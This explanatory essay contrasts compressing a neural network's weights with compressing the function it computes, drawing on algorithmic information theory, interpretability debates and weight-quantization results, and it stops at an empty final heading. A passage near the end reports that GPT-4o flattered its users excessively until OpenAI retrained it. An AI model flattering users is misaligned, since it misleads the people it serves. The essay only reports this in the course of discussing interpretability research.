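# Compressing a neural network's function versus compressing its parameters

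## What is the difference between describing a network's weights and describing what it computes?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. Its designers fix an architecture, the pattern of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps that turns an input into an output. Training then sets the weights so that the outputs suit the task. The network is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ is the full list of weights, and f is the architecture that combines the two. A small language model has over a hundred million weights, and large ones have thousands of times as many.

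Engineers want shorter descriptions of trained networks to make files smaller, while researchers who study how networks work want descriptions a person can follow. A list of the weights is complete, but it gives a reader almost no idea how the network recognises a cat or picks a word. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that the only compact description of a capable trained network is the objective, learning rule and architecture that produced it. Their argument could hold for descriptions of the weights and fail for descriptions of what the network computes, or the reverse, so the two need to be distinguished.

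### Four objects of description

The most literal description of a network gives the exact value of every weight. A description can instead give the function, which is the mapping from every possible input to its output, regardless of which weights produce it. A looser description gives the behaviour, which is the function on a stated input distribution (a range of inputs, with their frequencies) and within a stated tolerance. A description can also give the mechanism, which is the internal steps that lead from input to output.

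Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, distinguishes a network's function from its behaviour by defining two sets of weights. The function set contains every θ′ with f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for all x, where θ is the original weights. The behaviour set contains every θ′ whose outputs on a data sample differ from the original's by at most ε, on some chosen measure. The behaviour set includes the whole function set and is usually much bigger, so it offers more candidates when searching for a short description.

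*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between matching a network's behaviour and matching its mechanism. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also requires its intermediate values to closely match the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The match is again relative to a distribution of inputs and can be approximate.

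A network with three weights is enough to pull the four apart:

y = w1·x + w2·x + w3·ReLU(x − 10)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let w1 = 1.7318 and w2 = 0.2682, let w3 be any number, and suppose the network only receives inputs from 0 to 9. Then x − 10 is always negative, so the last term is zero and the network computes (1.7318 + 0.2682)·x = 2x.

| Object | What its description must contain, given the architecture | What it can omit |
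|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.7318, 0.2682 and every digit of w3 | Nothing |
| Function on all inputs | The sum w1 + w2 = 2, and the value of w3 | How the 2 splits into w1 and w2 |
| Behaviour on 0 to 9 | "Multiply by 2" | The split, and w3 |
| Mechanism on 0 to 9 | Two parallel paths that multiply x by 1.7318 and by 0.2682, an addition, and another path that stays at zero | The value of w3 |

The behaviour has the shortest description, but also the most fragile. If w3 = 5, the network outputs 34 at x = 12, while the rule "multiply by 2" gives 24, and no amount of testing between 0 and 9 would reveal the difference. Allowing errors of up to 0.1 makes the task easier still, because any slope between about 1.99 and 2.01 will do.

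The mechanism is harder to classify. A network that computed x + x would match the behaviour perfectly, and so would a table of ten answers if the inputs were whole numbers. Both would be wrong about the internal steps. Yet few people would feel they had learned much from knowing that the network gets 2 by adding 1.7318 and 0.2682. Whether an explanation may merge the two paths into one depends on how closely we decide its intermediate values must match the network's.

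### Counting the bits

Description length is the number of bits a sender must transmit for a receiver to rebuild an object, using a code they agreed on beforehand. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) sets up the problem this way. A figure in bits means little unless we know what the receiver already has. If both parties hold copies of the same two networks, a single bit is enough to pick one out, however large the networks are. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) makes the general point that a source that can emit only two messages conveys at most one bit, even if each message alone would need a very long program to produce. A sender could even transmit the means of training a network instead of its weights, provided the receiver can repeat the training.

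A concrete code helps. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write out a small network's units and connections and then encode each weight as a signed fraction. Under their scheme 0.1 is cheap, because it is 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 is expensive, because it is 1117/50,000. In the doubling network, w1 is 8659/5000 and w2 is 1341/5000. Written in binary, those numerators and denominators take 51 digits. The fraction 2/1 takes three. (The code also spends some bits on signs and on marking where each number ends.)

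The same paper warns against using the number of weights, or the sum of their sizes, as a measure of information. A numerically tiny weight can carry a lot of information in its later digits, and in principle one weight could hold an entire body of text. A search that penalised description length instead reduced a hand-built network for predicting nested addition formulas, such as ((1+1)+1), from 967 bits to 431, with almost no change in how well it predicted.

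The standard measure that does not depend on a particular choice of code is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object and then stops. A string of 10,000 ones has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π look random, but they also have very low complexity because a short program can compute them. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a fixed translator lets a program in one language run in another. Most strings have no short program. Grünwald and Vitányi show by counting that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits.

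No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound, but there is usually no way to tell how close that bound is to the true value. Producing a short description of a network therefore proves that one exists, but failing to find one, even after a long search, proves very little.

### Exact and approximate copies

A lossless code returns the object exactly, and a lossy code returns something within a stated error. Rate-distortion theory is the study of how many bits are needed for a given amount of error. With networks, "lossless" is ambiguous because it can refer to the weights or to the function. Rounding w1 and w2 in the doubling network to 1.7 and 0.3 permanently loses the original weights, but their sum is still 2, so the output is the same for every input. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*,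 would call that lossless because the outputs are identical. Koike-Akino instead calls it "exact-functional" because the original file cannot be recovered.

For lossy copies one needs a measure of the damage. The doubling network outputs a number, so the size of the error will serve. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and there the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If the original assigns probabilities P and the substitute assigns Q, then

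D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂( P(i) / Q(i) )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens i. The result is the average number of extra bits one pays for encoding outcomes drawn from P with a code designed for Q. Suppose the original gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each and the substitute gives them 3/4 and 1/4. The divergence is 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping P and Q generally changes the answer (here to 0.19).

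Koike-Akino used this measure to find how much storage each kind of freedom can save on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million weights. The method searches for alternative weights that an ordinary file compressor can make smaller. When the alternatives had to preserve the function exactly, the search saved about 14 kilobytes from a compressed file of 208.5 megabytes, or 0.007%. When they had to preserve behaviour only approximately, it saved up to 43.4 megabytes, or 20.8%, at a mean KL divergence of 0.0103 per token. The divergence appears to use natural logarithms, which would make it about 0.015 bits.

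Both savings are lower bounds, because the search tried only certain families of changes. The models' outputs can differ noticeably even when the average divergence is small. At a gentler setting, which saved 6.2% at a mean divergence of about 0.002, the two models' most likely next tokens still differed at roughly 27 positions per thousand. A low average also doesn't guarantee that long passages generated by the two models will stay similar, since each chosen token affects the ones after it.

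### From weights to function, but not back

Whoever has the weights and the architecture can run the network on any input, so a description of the two together is always a description of the function. In terms of length:

K(function) ≤ length(weights) + length(architecture) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the fixed cost of a program that runs networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) constructs such a program for one class of networks: it discards units whose weights are all zero, then lists the positions and values of the weights that remain. Behaviour comes along for free, and so does the mechanism, at least in the sense that anybody can watch every step.

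The reverse fails because many settings of the weights give one function. Koike-Akino has a compact illustration with two layers that each multiply by a matrix:

- A = [2 4; 4 8] followed by B = [½ ¼; 1 ½]
- A′ = [1 2; 1 2] followed by B′ = [1 1; 2 2]

Both pairs multiply to [2 4; 4 8], where semicolons separate the rows, so they give the same output for every input. The eight numbers in A and B take six distinct values, while those in A′ and B′ are all ones and twos, so the second pair takes less space to store. Someone who knows only the product cannot tell which pair the network contains.

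Farrugia-Roberts works out when a network with one hidden layer of tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) can be made smaller without changing its function at all. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias can merge into one whose outgoing weight is the sum, just as 1.7318 and 0.2682 merge into 2. Units that contribute nothing can be removed. But these cases are exceptional. For almost all settings of the weights, the only other settings with the same function come from reordering the hidden units or flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together.

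With ten hidden units, there are 10!·2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings of the weights. Choosing one of them takes only 32 bits, while the network's 31 weights occupy 992 bits in ordinary 32-bit storage. Within a fixed architecture, describing the function on all inputs may therefore take nearly as many bits as describing the weights. This fits the tiny exact saving on SmolLM2 and suggests that most of the possible saving comes from the choice of inputs and the tolerance. Finding that saving can be difficult, though. Farrugia-Roberts proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some slightly altered setting of the weights would need no more than a given number of units, so no known method solves this problem efficiently in every case.

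### Implementation efficiency

Ruffini (2016), in *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity*, puts function and weights into a single ratio. The implementation efficiency of a network is

E = K[f] / l(N)

where K[f] is the complexity of the function f and l(N) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the network's architecture and weights. Ruffini defines K[f] for functions with yes-or-no answers, as the complexity of the list of inputs that get a "yes". After some normalisation the ratio runs from 0 to 1. A network near 1 is about as simple as its function allows. A network near 0 is full of baggage, such as units whose output leads nowhere.

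The weights of the doubling network can require an arbitrarily long description. If w1 has a million random digits, w2 is 2 − w1, and w3 is zero, the weights have no description much shorter than a million digits, but the network still computes 2x for every input. So incompressible weights alone are not evidence that a network computes something complicated.

A large network's weights can also have a short description. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) shows how to translate short programs, such as one that checks whether a number is prime, into ReLU networks. The network agrees with the program on every input from 1 to N, and its weights repeat so much that a code can store a repeated stretch once, with a count. For the prime checker, the upper bound on description length grows only with the logarithm of N, so raising N from a thousand to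 a million roughly doubles the bound. However, these weights come from a translation procedure, and training need not produce weights this orderly.

Nobody can calculate Ruffini's ratio for a real trained network, because its numerator and denominator are both uncomputable. Researchers can find an upper bound for each, but dividing one upper bound by the other doesn't bound the ratio.

### Short is not the same as readable

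Some descriptions, such as Johannes Kepler's three laws of planetary motion, are both short and usable by a student. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) opens with Kepler, who condensed two decades of observations into those laws, and it traces a growing view among computer scientists that to understand something is to compress it. The laws are also lossy, because they ignore the planets' pull on one another.

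A compressed file of weights is shorter than the original and, if anything, harder to read. Lillicrap and Kording similarly argue that compressed image classifiers remain beyond human understanding. Gauderis and colleagues separately measure how much it takes to state a network's parts and wiring and how much it takes to relate those parts to ideas a person already has. Reducing the first can increase the second. They expect the two to fall together much of the time because they conjecture that the regularities a capable network exploits tend to be ones humans can grasp, but their formal results don't depend on this conjecture.

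Readable descriptions, by contrast, can be incomplete. "It doubles small numbers" is clear but omits w3. Gauderis and colleagues accept that interpretations are usually partial in practice. They treat an explanation as one part of a message, with the other part containing the corrections the receiver needs to recover what the network does. For the doubling network on all inputs, the correction is one line, which adds w3·(x − 10) when x is above 10. For a language model, the corrections might take nearly as many bits as the weights, and then even a clear explanation would account for very little of the network.

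## What does the incompressibility argument claim, and about which of the two?

Lillicrap, a researcher at DeepMind, and Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote their 2019 paper largely for people who study brains. Many neuroscientists try to explain a brain by working out what its cells respond to and how they connect. Artificial networks allow an unusually clean test of that approach because researchers can read every weight and activation. Lillicrap and Kording argue that even this complete access doesn't yield a compact account of a trained network. They conjecture that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may likewise be far easier to understand than the finished brain. Their paper opens with a contrast about weights, but most of the argument is about what networks do.

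### The steps of the argument

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's millions of weights hold what it has learned about many kinds of object in many kinds of scene. People can read the code and explain it to one another, but they can't do that with the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording count something as understanding only if people can communicate it and it still works when they apply it to the task. They write that, at least so far, "compactness is necessary for what we would call a meaningful understanding".

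They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to make a tic-tac-toe player unbeatable, although the game has several thousand possible positions. Go has no such short list, because its rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning a few apply often and a huge number apply rarely. A player who learned only the common ones would still play badly.

Recognising objects is more like Go. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the world, which they argue supplies most of the information in a trained network. However one rewrites a network that can tell a spaniel from a setter, it has to store the difference somewhere. In 2019 they estimated that engineers could not readily shrink networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. At one byte each, those parameters would take up about as much space as thirty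 pages of text.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that there is a middle level of description between single cells and behaviour, though some neuroscientists hope for one. Temperature and pressure provide such a level for a gas, because they predict much of what it will do without the positions of all its molecules. But a gas's pressure doesn't depend on which molecule is where, whereas a network that swapped its knowledge of cats with its knowledge of buses would get both wrong. Lillicrap and Kording also argue against settling for a rough model, because they think lossy models don't work in complex domains. They concede that somebody may yet find an intermediate language for describing what networks do. Until then, they recommend studying objectives (what training rewards), learning rules (how the weights change in response) and architectures.

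### Three claims

Lillicrap and Kording use "non-communicable parameters" to mean weights. The points about Go and the complicated world are about behaviour over a wide range of inputs, and the demand for something people can communicate is about readability. These are three separate claims, and each would need different evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it | What Lillicrap and Kording offer |
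|---|---|---|
| Weights: no short description reproduces them | A proof that every program that prints them is long | The number of parameters, and the difficulty of shrinking networks |
| Behaviour: no short description reproduces the network's answers over a wide range of inputs | A proof that the answers hold many bits that nothing shorter predicts | The complicated world, and the heavy tail in Go |
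| Readability: no description that a person could learn does the task well | A reason why every possible vocabulary would fail, including those nobody has invented | The contrast between tic-tac-toe and Go |

The behaviour claim is the strongest. Incompressible behaviour implies incompressible weights, because the weights and architecture together determine the behaviour. Incompressible behaviour also rules out a short readable account of that network's answers, although a person might still find a readable way to do the same task with different mistakes. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the doubling network with a million random digits in its weights showed.

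The paper gives little support for the claim that the weights can't be compressed. Failed attempts to shrink a file are weak evidence that it can't be shrunk, and Lillicrap and Kording's contrast suggests that the code, the data and the random seed could replace the weights. "Non-communicable" is better read as the claim that people can't learn much from hearing a million weights read aloud.

Lillicrap and Kording's point about the complicated world is better evidence, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a network answers a million yes-or-no questions whose answers are as unpredictable as coin flips. For nearly every such list of answers, any description that restores all of them needs about a million bits. Allowing a fraction p of them to be wrong lowers the requirement to

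1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits per question. With 5% errors, that comes to 0.714 bits per question, or 714,000 bits altogether. No choice of vocabulary gets around this limit. Real facts are partly predictable from one another (most birds fly, most capitals are large), so the true figure for a network that knows a million facts is lower, and nobody knows by how much. But the reasoning is sound wherever a task depends on a large stock of loosely related facts.

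Go is different because perfect play has a very short description. The rules of the game fit on a page, and a short program could in principle find the best move in any position by following every continuation to the end of the game, though no computer could ever finish running it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without human games to copy, so its knowledge didn't come from a complicated world outside the game. A player needs the long tail of rules to avoid an impossible search. Go is therefore good evidence for the readability claim but poor evidence for the behaviour claim, at least when description length ignores running time.

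"Short" needs a definition too. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes a formal test for whether a network has a "succinct algorithm". A network that takes n bits to write down passes if a more abstract description of its computation takes no more than f(n) bits, where f is a chosen function that grows more slowly than n. For a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, the description can be about 350 kilobytes if f is the square root, but only 43 bits if f is the base-2 logarithm. A network might easily pass one version and fail the other, so saying that it has no compact description means little unless we specify f.

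### Do many parameters mean a complicated function?

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with a million hidden units can learn XOR, and a four-row table still describes its behaviour on the four possible inputs, so a large number of parameters doesn't imply a complicated function.

Extra size can even make a network easier to analyse. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) compare networks of different sizes trained on XOR in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* Those with few hidden units follow complicated paths during training and often fail to learn the task completely. Large ones reliably succeed and take similar paths, and theorists can write the path as a formula for networks with infinitely many hidden units and certain starting conditions. This is evidence against using size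 as a measure of complexity. However, the formulas describe how idealised networks learn, so they couldn't be used to work out what a large language model knows about chemistry.

In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the speaker defending interpretability argues that networks are compressible. A network with more weights than training data points could memorise the data and fail on new cases. If it does well on new cases instead, the speaker says, the algorithm inside it must have a shorter description than its weights. The speaker concludes that the network's real units are something other than neurons, and possibly much simpler.

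The inference is plausible but isn't a theorem, because a program that stores every training picture and gives a new one the label of its closest match can also do well on new cases, even though its description is as long as the data. The conclusion is also weak. ImageNet has over a million labelled pictures in a thousand categories, and each label takes about ten bits, so a description of ten million bits could still be shorter than the list of labels. That is far shorter than the weights of most image classifiers, but much too long for a person to read. The argument in this form doesn't apply to large language models, which usually train on many more tokens than they have weights.

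Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, cites measurements against the recipe-only view. Convolutional networks process images by applying the same small filters all over a picture. Lindsay agrees that one-line descriptions of single units, such as "face detector", are woefully incomplete, but expects that more compact descriptions of the whole network exist. One reason is that the "lottery ticket" method produces networks that work as well as dense ones with only a fraction of the weights. Another is a finding that as many as 95% of a model's weights could be guessed from the other 5%.

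Both results count against the idea that every weight carries separate information, but neither comes close to giving a readable description. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has about 60 million weights, and 5% of that is 3 million. Lillicrap and Kording's own estimate is much lower, at 100,000 parameters, but that is still far too many for a person to learn. The estimate reflects what engineers had achieved by 2019 and doesn't rule out a smaller number, although experiments in which small networks learn to copy large ones have also run into limits.

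### What the recipe leaves out

Running the 100 lines of code without any data produces an untrained network, which can't tell a dog from a lorry. Training it also requires the pictures, and Lindsay calls the dataset an "undeniably non-compact component" of deep learning. If most of a network's information comes from the world, a recipe without data leaves out most of that information. The recipe therefore passes Lillicrap and Kording's test for communication but fails their test that the description should still work. For Go, the recipe does much better because the program can generate all its practice material from the rules of the game.

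Lindsay wonders whether sufficient statistics, meaning summary numbers that keep everything relevant in the images, could replace the dataset. Models that generate realistic images suggest that such a summary is possible. But those models are also large neural networks, so we would have another set of weights to explain.

The recipe can also fail to determine the mechanism. Saxe and colleagues describe how the size of a network's initial weights affects its internal representations. When the initial weights are small, the network reliably represents two items similarly if it treats them similarly. When they are large, the network still answers correctly, but its representations are idiosyncratic. A researcher who knew only the objective, learning rule and architecture couldn't say which kind of network would result.

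Saxe and colleagues' larger complaint is that Lillicrap and Kording's programme is hard to carry out. Neuroscientists would have to form hypotheses about design choices, but the field has no general principles for making those choices, and it is hard to work out how a design leads to performance. Saxe and colleagues would rather simplify networks until the mathematics becomes tractable and then test the resulting predictions on animals and people. This approach still focuses on learning but drops the assumption that nothing between a network's design and its performance can be understood.

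Ierusalem and Senin (2019) replied within months in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a series of numbered aphorisms. They say that understanding a network's code isn't the same as understanding the network. Programmers can trace how a mistake in ordinary code affects everything else, but they often can't do this for a mistake in an architecture. Ierusalem and Senin would say that someone understands networks if that person could hear that the best model for a task has 100 layers and correctly reply that 101 would be better.

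They also imagine a model with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, and argue that we would still understand the code better, even though it is no longer the compact part. This is a good objection to treating compactness as the essence of understanding. An encyclopaedia is long and hard to compress by much, but people can still use it because they can look up one entry without learning the others, which they can't do with a list of weights.

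Ierusalem and Senin's positive proposal is less convincing. They want a description at every level of abstraction, with no surprises between levels and no conflict with new facts. Hardly any science meets that standard. On the gas analogy they are close to Lillicrap and Kording, since they too think we can learn very little about a complicated system from a few summary quantities. They would add more levels of description, whereas Lillicrap and Kording would go back to the recipe.

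### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott restated the argument, this time about much larger models, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They criticized mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by identifying the internal parts responsible for each task. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for more of this work and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

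Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the weights to such an explanation. If it were possible, the model could probably have been far simpler. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

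This passage moves from weights to behaviour to readability in a few sentences. The terabytes are the size of the parameter file, which can be much larger than a description of the function it computes, as XOR and the doubling network show. The remark about simpler models is about behaviour, but it is persuasive only if a short description would also run quickly, and for Go it wouldn't. Hinton's remark is the best evidence of the three, because programmers spent decades trying to write rules for vision and failed. But it is evidence against simple rules stated in ordinary concepts, and it doesn't rule out the intermediate language that Lillicrap and Kording consider possible.

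Limiting the description to a kilobyte also makes the argument too easy to win. Nobody could repair a car engine or apply a tax code using only a one-paragraph description of it. If engineers could explain a terabyte model in a few thousand pages, they would have compressed it by a factor of roughly 100,000, and most people would call that an enormous success.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, addresses the worry that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them grow until they are useless. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. That is a reason to expect experiments on networks to be easy, but it doesn't limit how long the explanation will be. A printed table of random digits is also closed,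 deterministic and made by people, and it has no short explanation. Potts allows that current methods may fall short and treats the worry as a reason to look for better ones.

A deeper disagreement is about whether there is anything readable to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that a model contains specific processes humans can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. The essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* reports that researchers are finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts that carry out a particular task. Each such circuit proves that a readable description exists for its task, but it can't show that one exists for the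 rest of the network, where the rarer knowledge may well dominate.

### How much is a partial description worth?

Lillicrap and Kording's reply about lossy models depends on the inference that if the rules have a heavy tail, a description that leaves out the tail doesn't work. To test this inference, suppose a task needs a million rules, each case calls for exactly one of them, and the k-th most common rule comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k. A description containing only the thousand most common rules would be a thousandth of the full length and cover 52% of cases. But covering 99% of cases takes about 866,000 rules, so a description with near-complete coverage is not much shorter than the full one.

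Whether 52% coverage is useful depends on what happens in the other cases. Someone sorting photographs could apply the thousand rules where they fit and pass the rest to a colleague. A Go player, however, has to choose about a hundred moves in a game. Even with 99% coverage, the chance of having a rule for all hundred is only 37%, if the cases are independent. This overstates the problem somewhat, because a missing rule doesn't always mean a losing move. Lillicrap and Kording are right about tasks where people must rely on the description alone and mistakes add up, but their reply doesn't apply to every use of a description.

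Hendrycks and Hiscott apply the same point to safety. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, and that those cases are often the dangerous ones. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people asked to explain things look for general patterns and can overlook exceptions. They also describe a 2021 study of BERT, a language model, in which researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron. The pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences, so a partial description can look complete until the inputs change.

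Still, Hendrycks and Hiscott rely on partial descriptions themselves. They recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. A pattern that stands for honesty leaves out nearly everything else in the model, including the edge cases. If that is good enough for changing a model's behaviour, then some descriptions can be useful without covering the edge cases.

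Potts gives two examples of engineering advances that didn't require an account of the whole network. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for a competing family of models. Researchers studying how models track word order found the limits of the early method, and its replacements helped models process much longer texts.

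Potts admits that safety has fewer such examples. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts would rely on adversarial testing for near-term decisions about model safety, and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. A partial description is often enough to show that a model has some ability or habit, but showing that it lacks one is much harder because the exception may be anywhere in the tail that the description leaves out.

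## How far can the weights themselves be compressed?

The most obvious way to describe a trained network compactly is to compress its weight file. Lossless methods shrink the file by about a third, and lossy ones can shrink it by seven eighths, with some loss of accuracy.

### Exact storage

Most large language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent (the power of two that sets the rough size), and seven bits give the mantissa (the digits). The weight 0.0137, for example, is about +1.754 × 2⁻⁷.

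Nearly all the redundancy in the weights is in the exponent. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in recent language models, and that a typical exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information. Signs and mantissas are close to random. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured 6.97 bits of information in the seven-bit mantissa. A code that compresses each exponent separately and stores the other bits unchanged therefore needs at least about 10.6 bits per weight (1 + 2.6 + 7). Zhang and colleagues' format, DFloat11, comes close to this limit by giving short codes to common exponents. It stores 15 models at 10.9 to 11.5 bits per weight, and it shrinks Llama 3.1 405B from 812 gigabytes to 551 with bit-for-bit identical output.

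Exponents cluster because weights have a typical size. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) note that weights start between −1 and 1 and seldom leave that range during training. They suspect that small constants in the training algorithm also keep weights from getting extremely small. By a rough calculation, if the weights were independent draws from a bell curve, their exponents would carry about 2.5 bits of information each. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three leading models. So a lossless compressor saves about as much on a trained network as it would on random draws from a bell curve.

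The order of the weights hardly helps compression either. Hershcovitch and colleagues shuffled a model's weights at random and found that the exponents compressed almost equally well, to within 0.05%, even though shuffling makes the network useless. Bravo and colleagues found some regularity when they coded neighbouring exponents in groups of four, but it saved at most 0.43 bits per weight.

Models that already use 8-bit weights can't be compressed as much. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced the size of language models in this format by 9.8% to 14.8%, and shrank DeepSeek-R1 from 623 gigabytes to 530. They also derived a "compression limit" of 4.67 bits per weight, but that figure includes only one bit for the mantissa. Storing a 16-bit model exactly requires all seven mantissa bits, which raises the total to about 10.7 bits per weight.

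These figures apply only to codes that ignore how the weights relate to one another, so another kind of exact description could still be shorter.

### Lossy methods

Storing weights exactly preserves a lot of information the network doesn't need. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that some popular models compress to less than half their size because their weights had been rounded after training, which left many mantissa bits at zero. Further training fills those bits with noise again and eliminates the extra saving.

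Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. The file must also record which weights remain, which reduces the saving. If half of them remain in no particular pattern, recording their locations takes one bit per original weight. Pruning half of a 4-bit model therefore gives 2 + 1 = 3 bits per original weight, the same size as rounding every weight to 3 bits.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. Using two factors of rank 1,024 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix halves the storage, from 16.8 million entries to 8.4 million. The network stays accurate only if its output depends little on the directions that the factors leave out.

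Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) judge that, of the three methods, quantization gives large language models the best performance per bit, with little loss at 4 bits per weight or slightly fewer.

Information theory limits how well any rounding scheme can do. For numbers that follow a bell curve with variance 1, a code with K bits per number has a mean squared error of at least

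D = 4^(−K)

At 4 bits per weight, the typical error is at least 6% of a typical weight, and at 2 bits it is at least 25%. Engineers can apply this limit to real networks because a standard preprocessing step mixes the entries of each weight matrix until they look like random draws from a bell curve. The network reverses the mixing when it runs.

Balın (2026), in *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding*, scores formats by how many bits an ideal code would need for the same error. Among 4-bit formats, the best method that rounds each weight separately scores 3.36. Balın's method decodes each weight from a sliding window over the stored bits, so neighbouring weights share some of them, and it scores 3.93. Better rounding can therefore save only another 0.07 bits per weight at this error. On a model with 70 billion weights, each extra bit per weight cuts the KL divergence from the original model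 by a factor of about four.

At 2 bits per weight, a model is clearly worse but still works. Prutianova, Bogdanova and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable Vector Quantization for Large Language Models*, compressed Llama-3-70B from 140 gigabytes to roughly 17.5. Average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions fell from 75.4% to 72.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 2.59 to 4.48 on a set of Wikipedia articles. This means the model's loss rose 58%, from 1.37 to 2.16 bits per token. Multiple-choice accuracy fell much less because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few wrong ones.

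### Size follows the parameter count

A file at 2 bits per weight is 17.5 gigabytes for any network with 70 billion weights, including one that has learned nothing. Finer coding doesn't change this much. For small rounding steps, *LazyWeights* (2026) gives the cost per weight as

H ≈ h − log₂ Δ

where Δ is the size of the step and h depends on how widely the weights are spread. Neither term refers to what the network does. Halving the step adds one bit to every weight, whether or not the extra precision matters.

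Qiu and colleagues give the extreme case of a network with billions of random weights that is trained briefly on a few examples. It must have a short description, since a few lines of code can regenerate the random weights and the examples are small. But its weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank, and rounding them too coarsely changes the outputs, so every method in the previous section would produce a file of many gigabytes.

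In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) made an early comparison between the size of a network's weights and the size of its training labels. Listing the labels of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, takes 166,000 bits. The weights of a good classifier took more than 428 million bits in raw form and more than 14 million after the best compression they could cite. The list of labels can't replace the network because it doesn't help classify new pictures. Still, the compressed weights are over 80 times as long as the list, and it is hard to believe that the network needed all those bits.

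The upper bound that a compressed weight file puts on the complexity of the function is therefore probably a very loose one.

### Reordering the neurons

One source of waste is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose a layer has 4,096 hidden neurons, each with 1,024 incoming and 1,024 outgoing weights. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights changes the file but not the function, because the next step adds up the neurons' contributions and a sum doesn't depend on the order. There are 4,096! possible orders, and the receiver doesn't care which one arrives. The sender could list the neurons by the size of their first weight, for example, and use a code that takes advantage of the sorting. The most that this can save is

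log₂(4,096!) ≈ 43,250 bits

The layer has 8.4 million weights, which take up 134 million bits at 16 bits each, so the saving is 0.03%. Even at 2 bits per weight it is only 0.26%.

ReLU neurons have another exact symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The sender could therefore scale each neuron so that one of its weights is 1 or −1, and send only that weight's sign. This saves at most 16 bits per neuron, or about 65,500 bits (0.05%) for the layer. Both results are consistent with the tiny saving that Koike-Akino found on SmolLM2 while preserving the function exactly.

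### Flat directions

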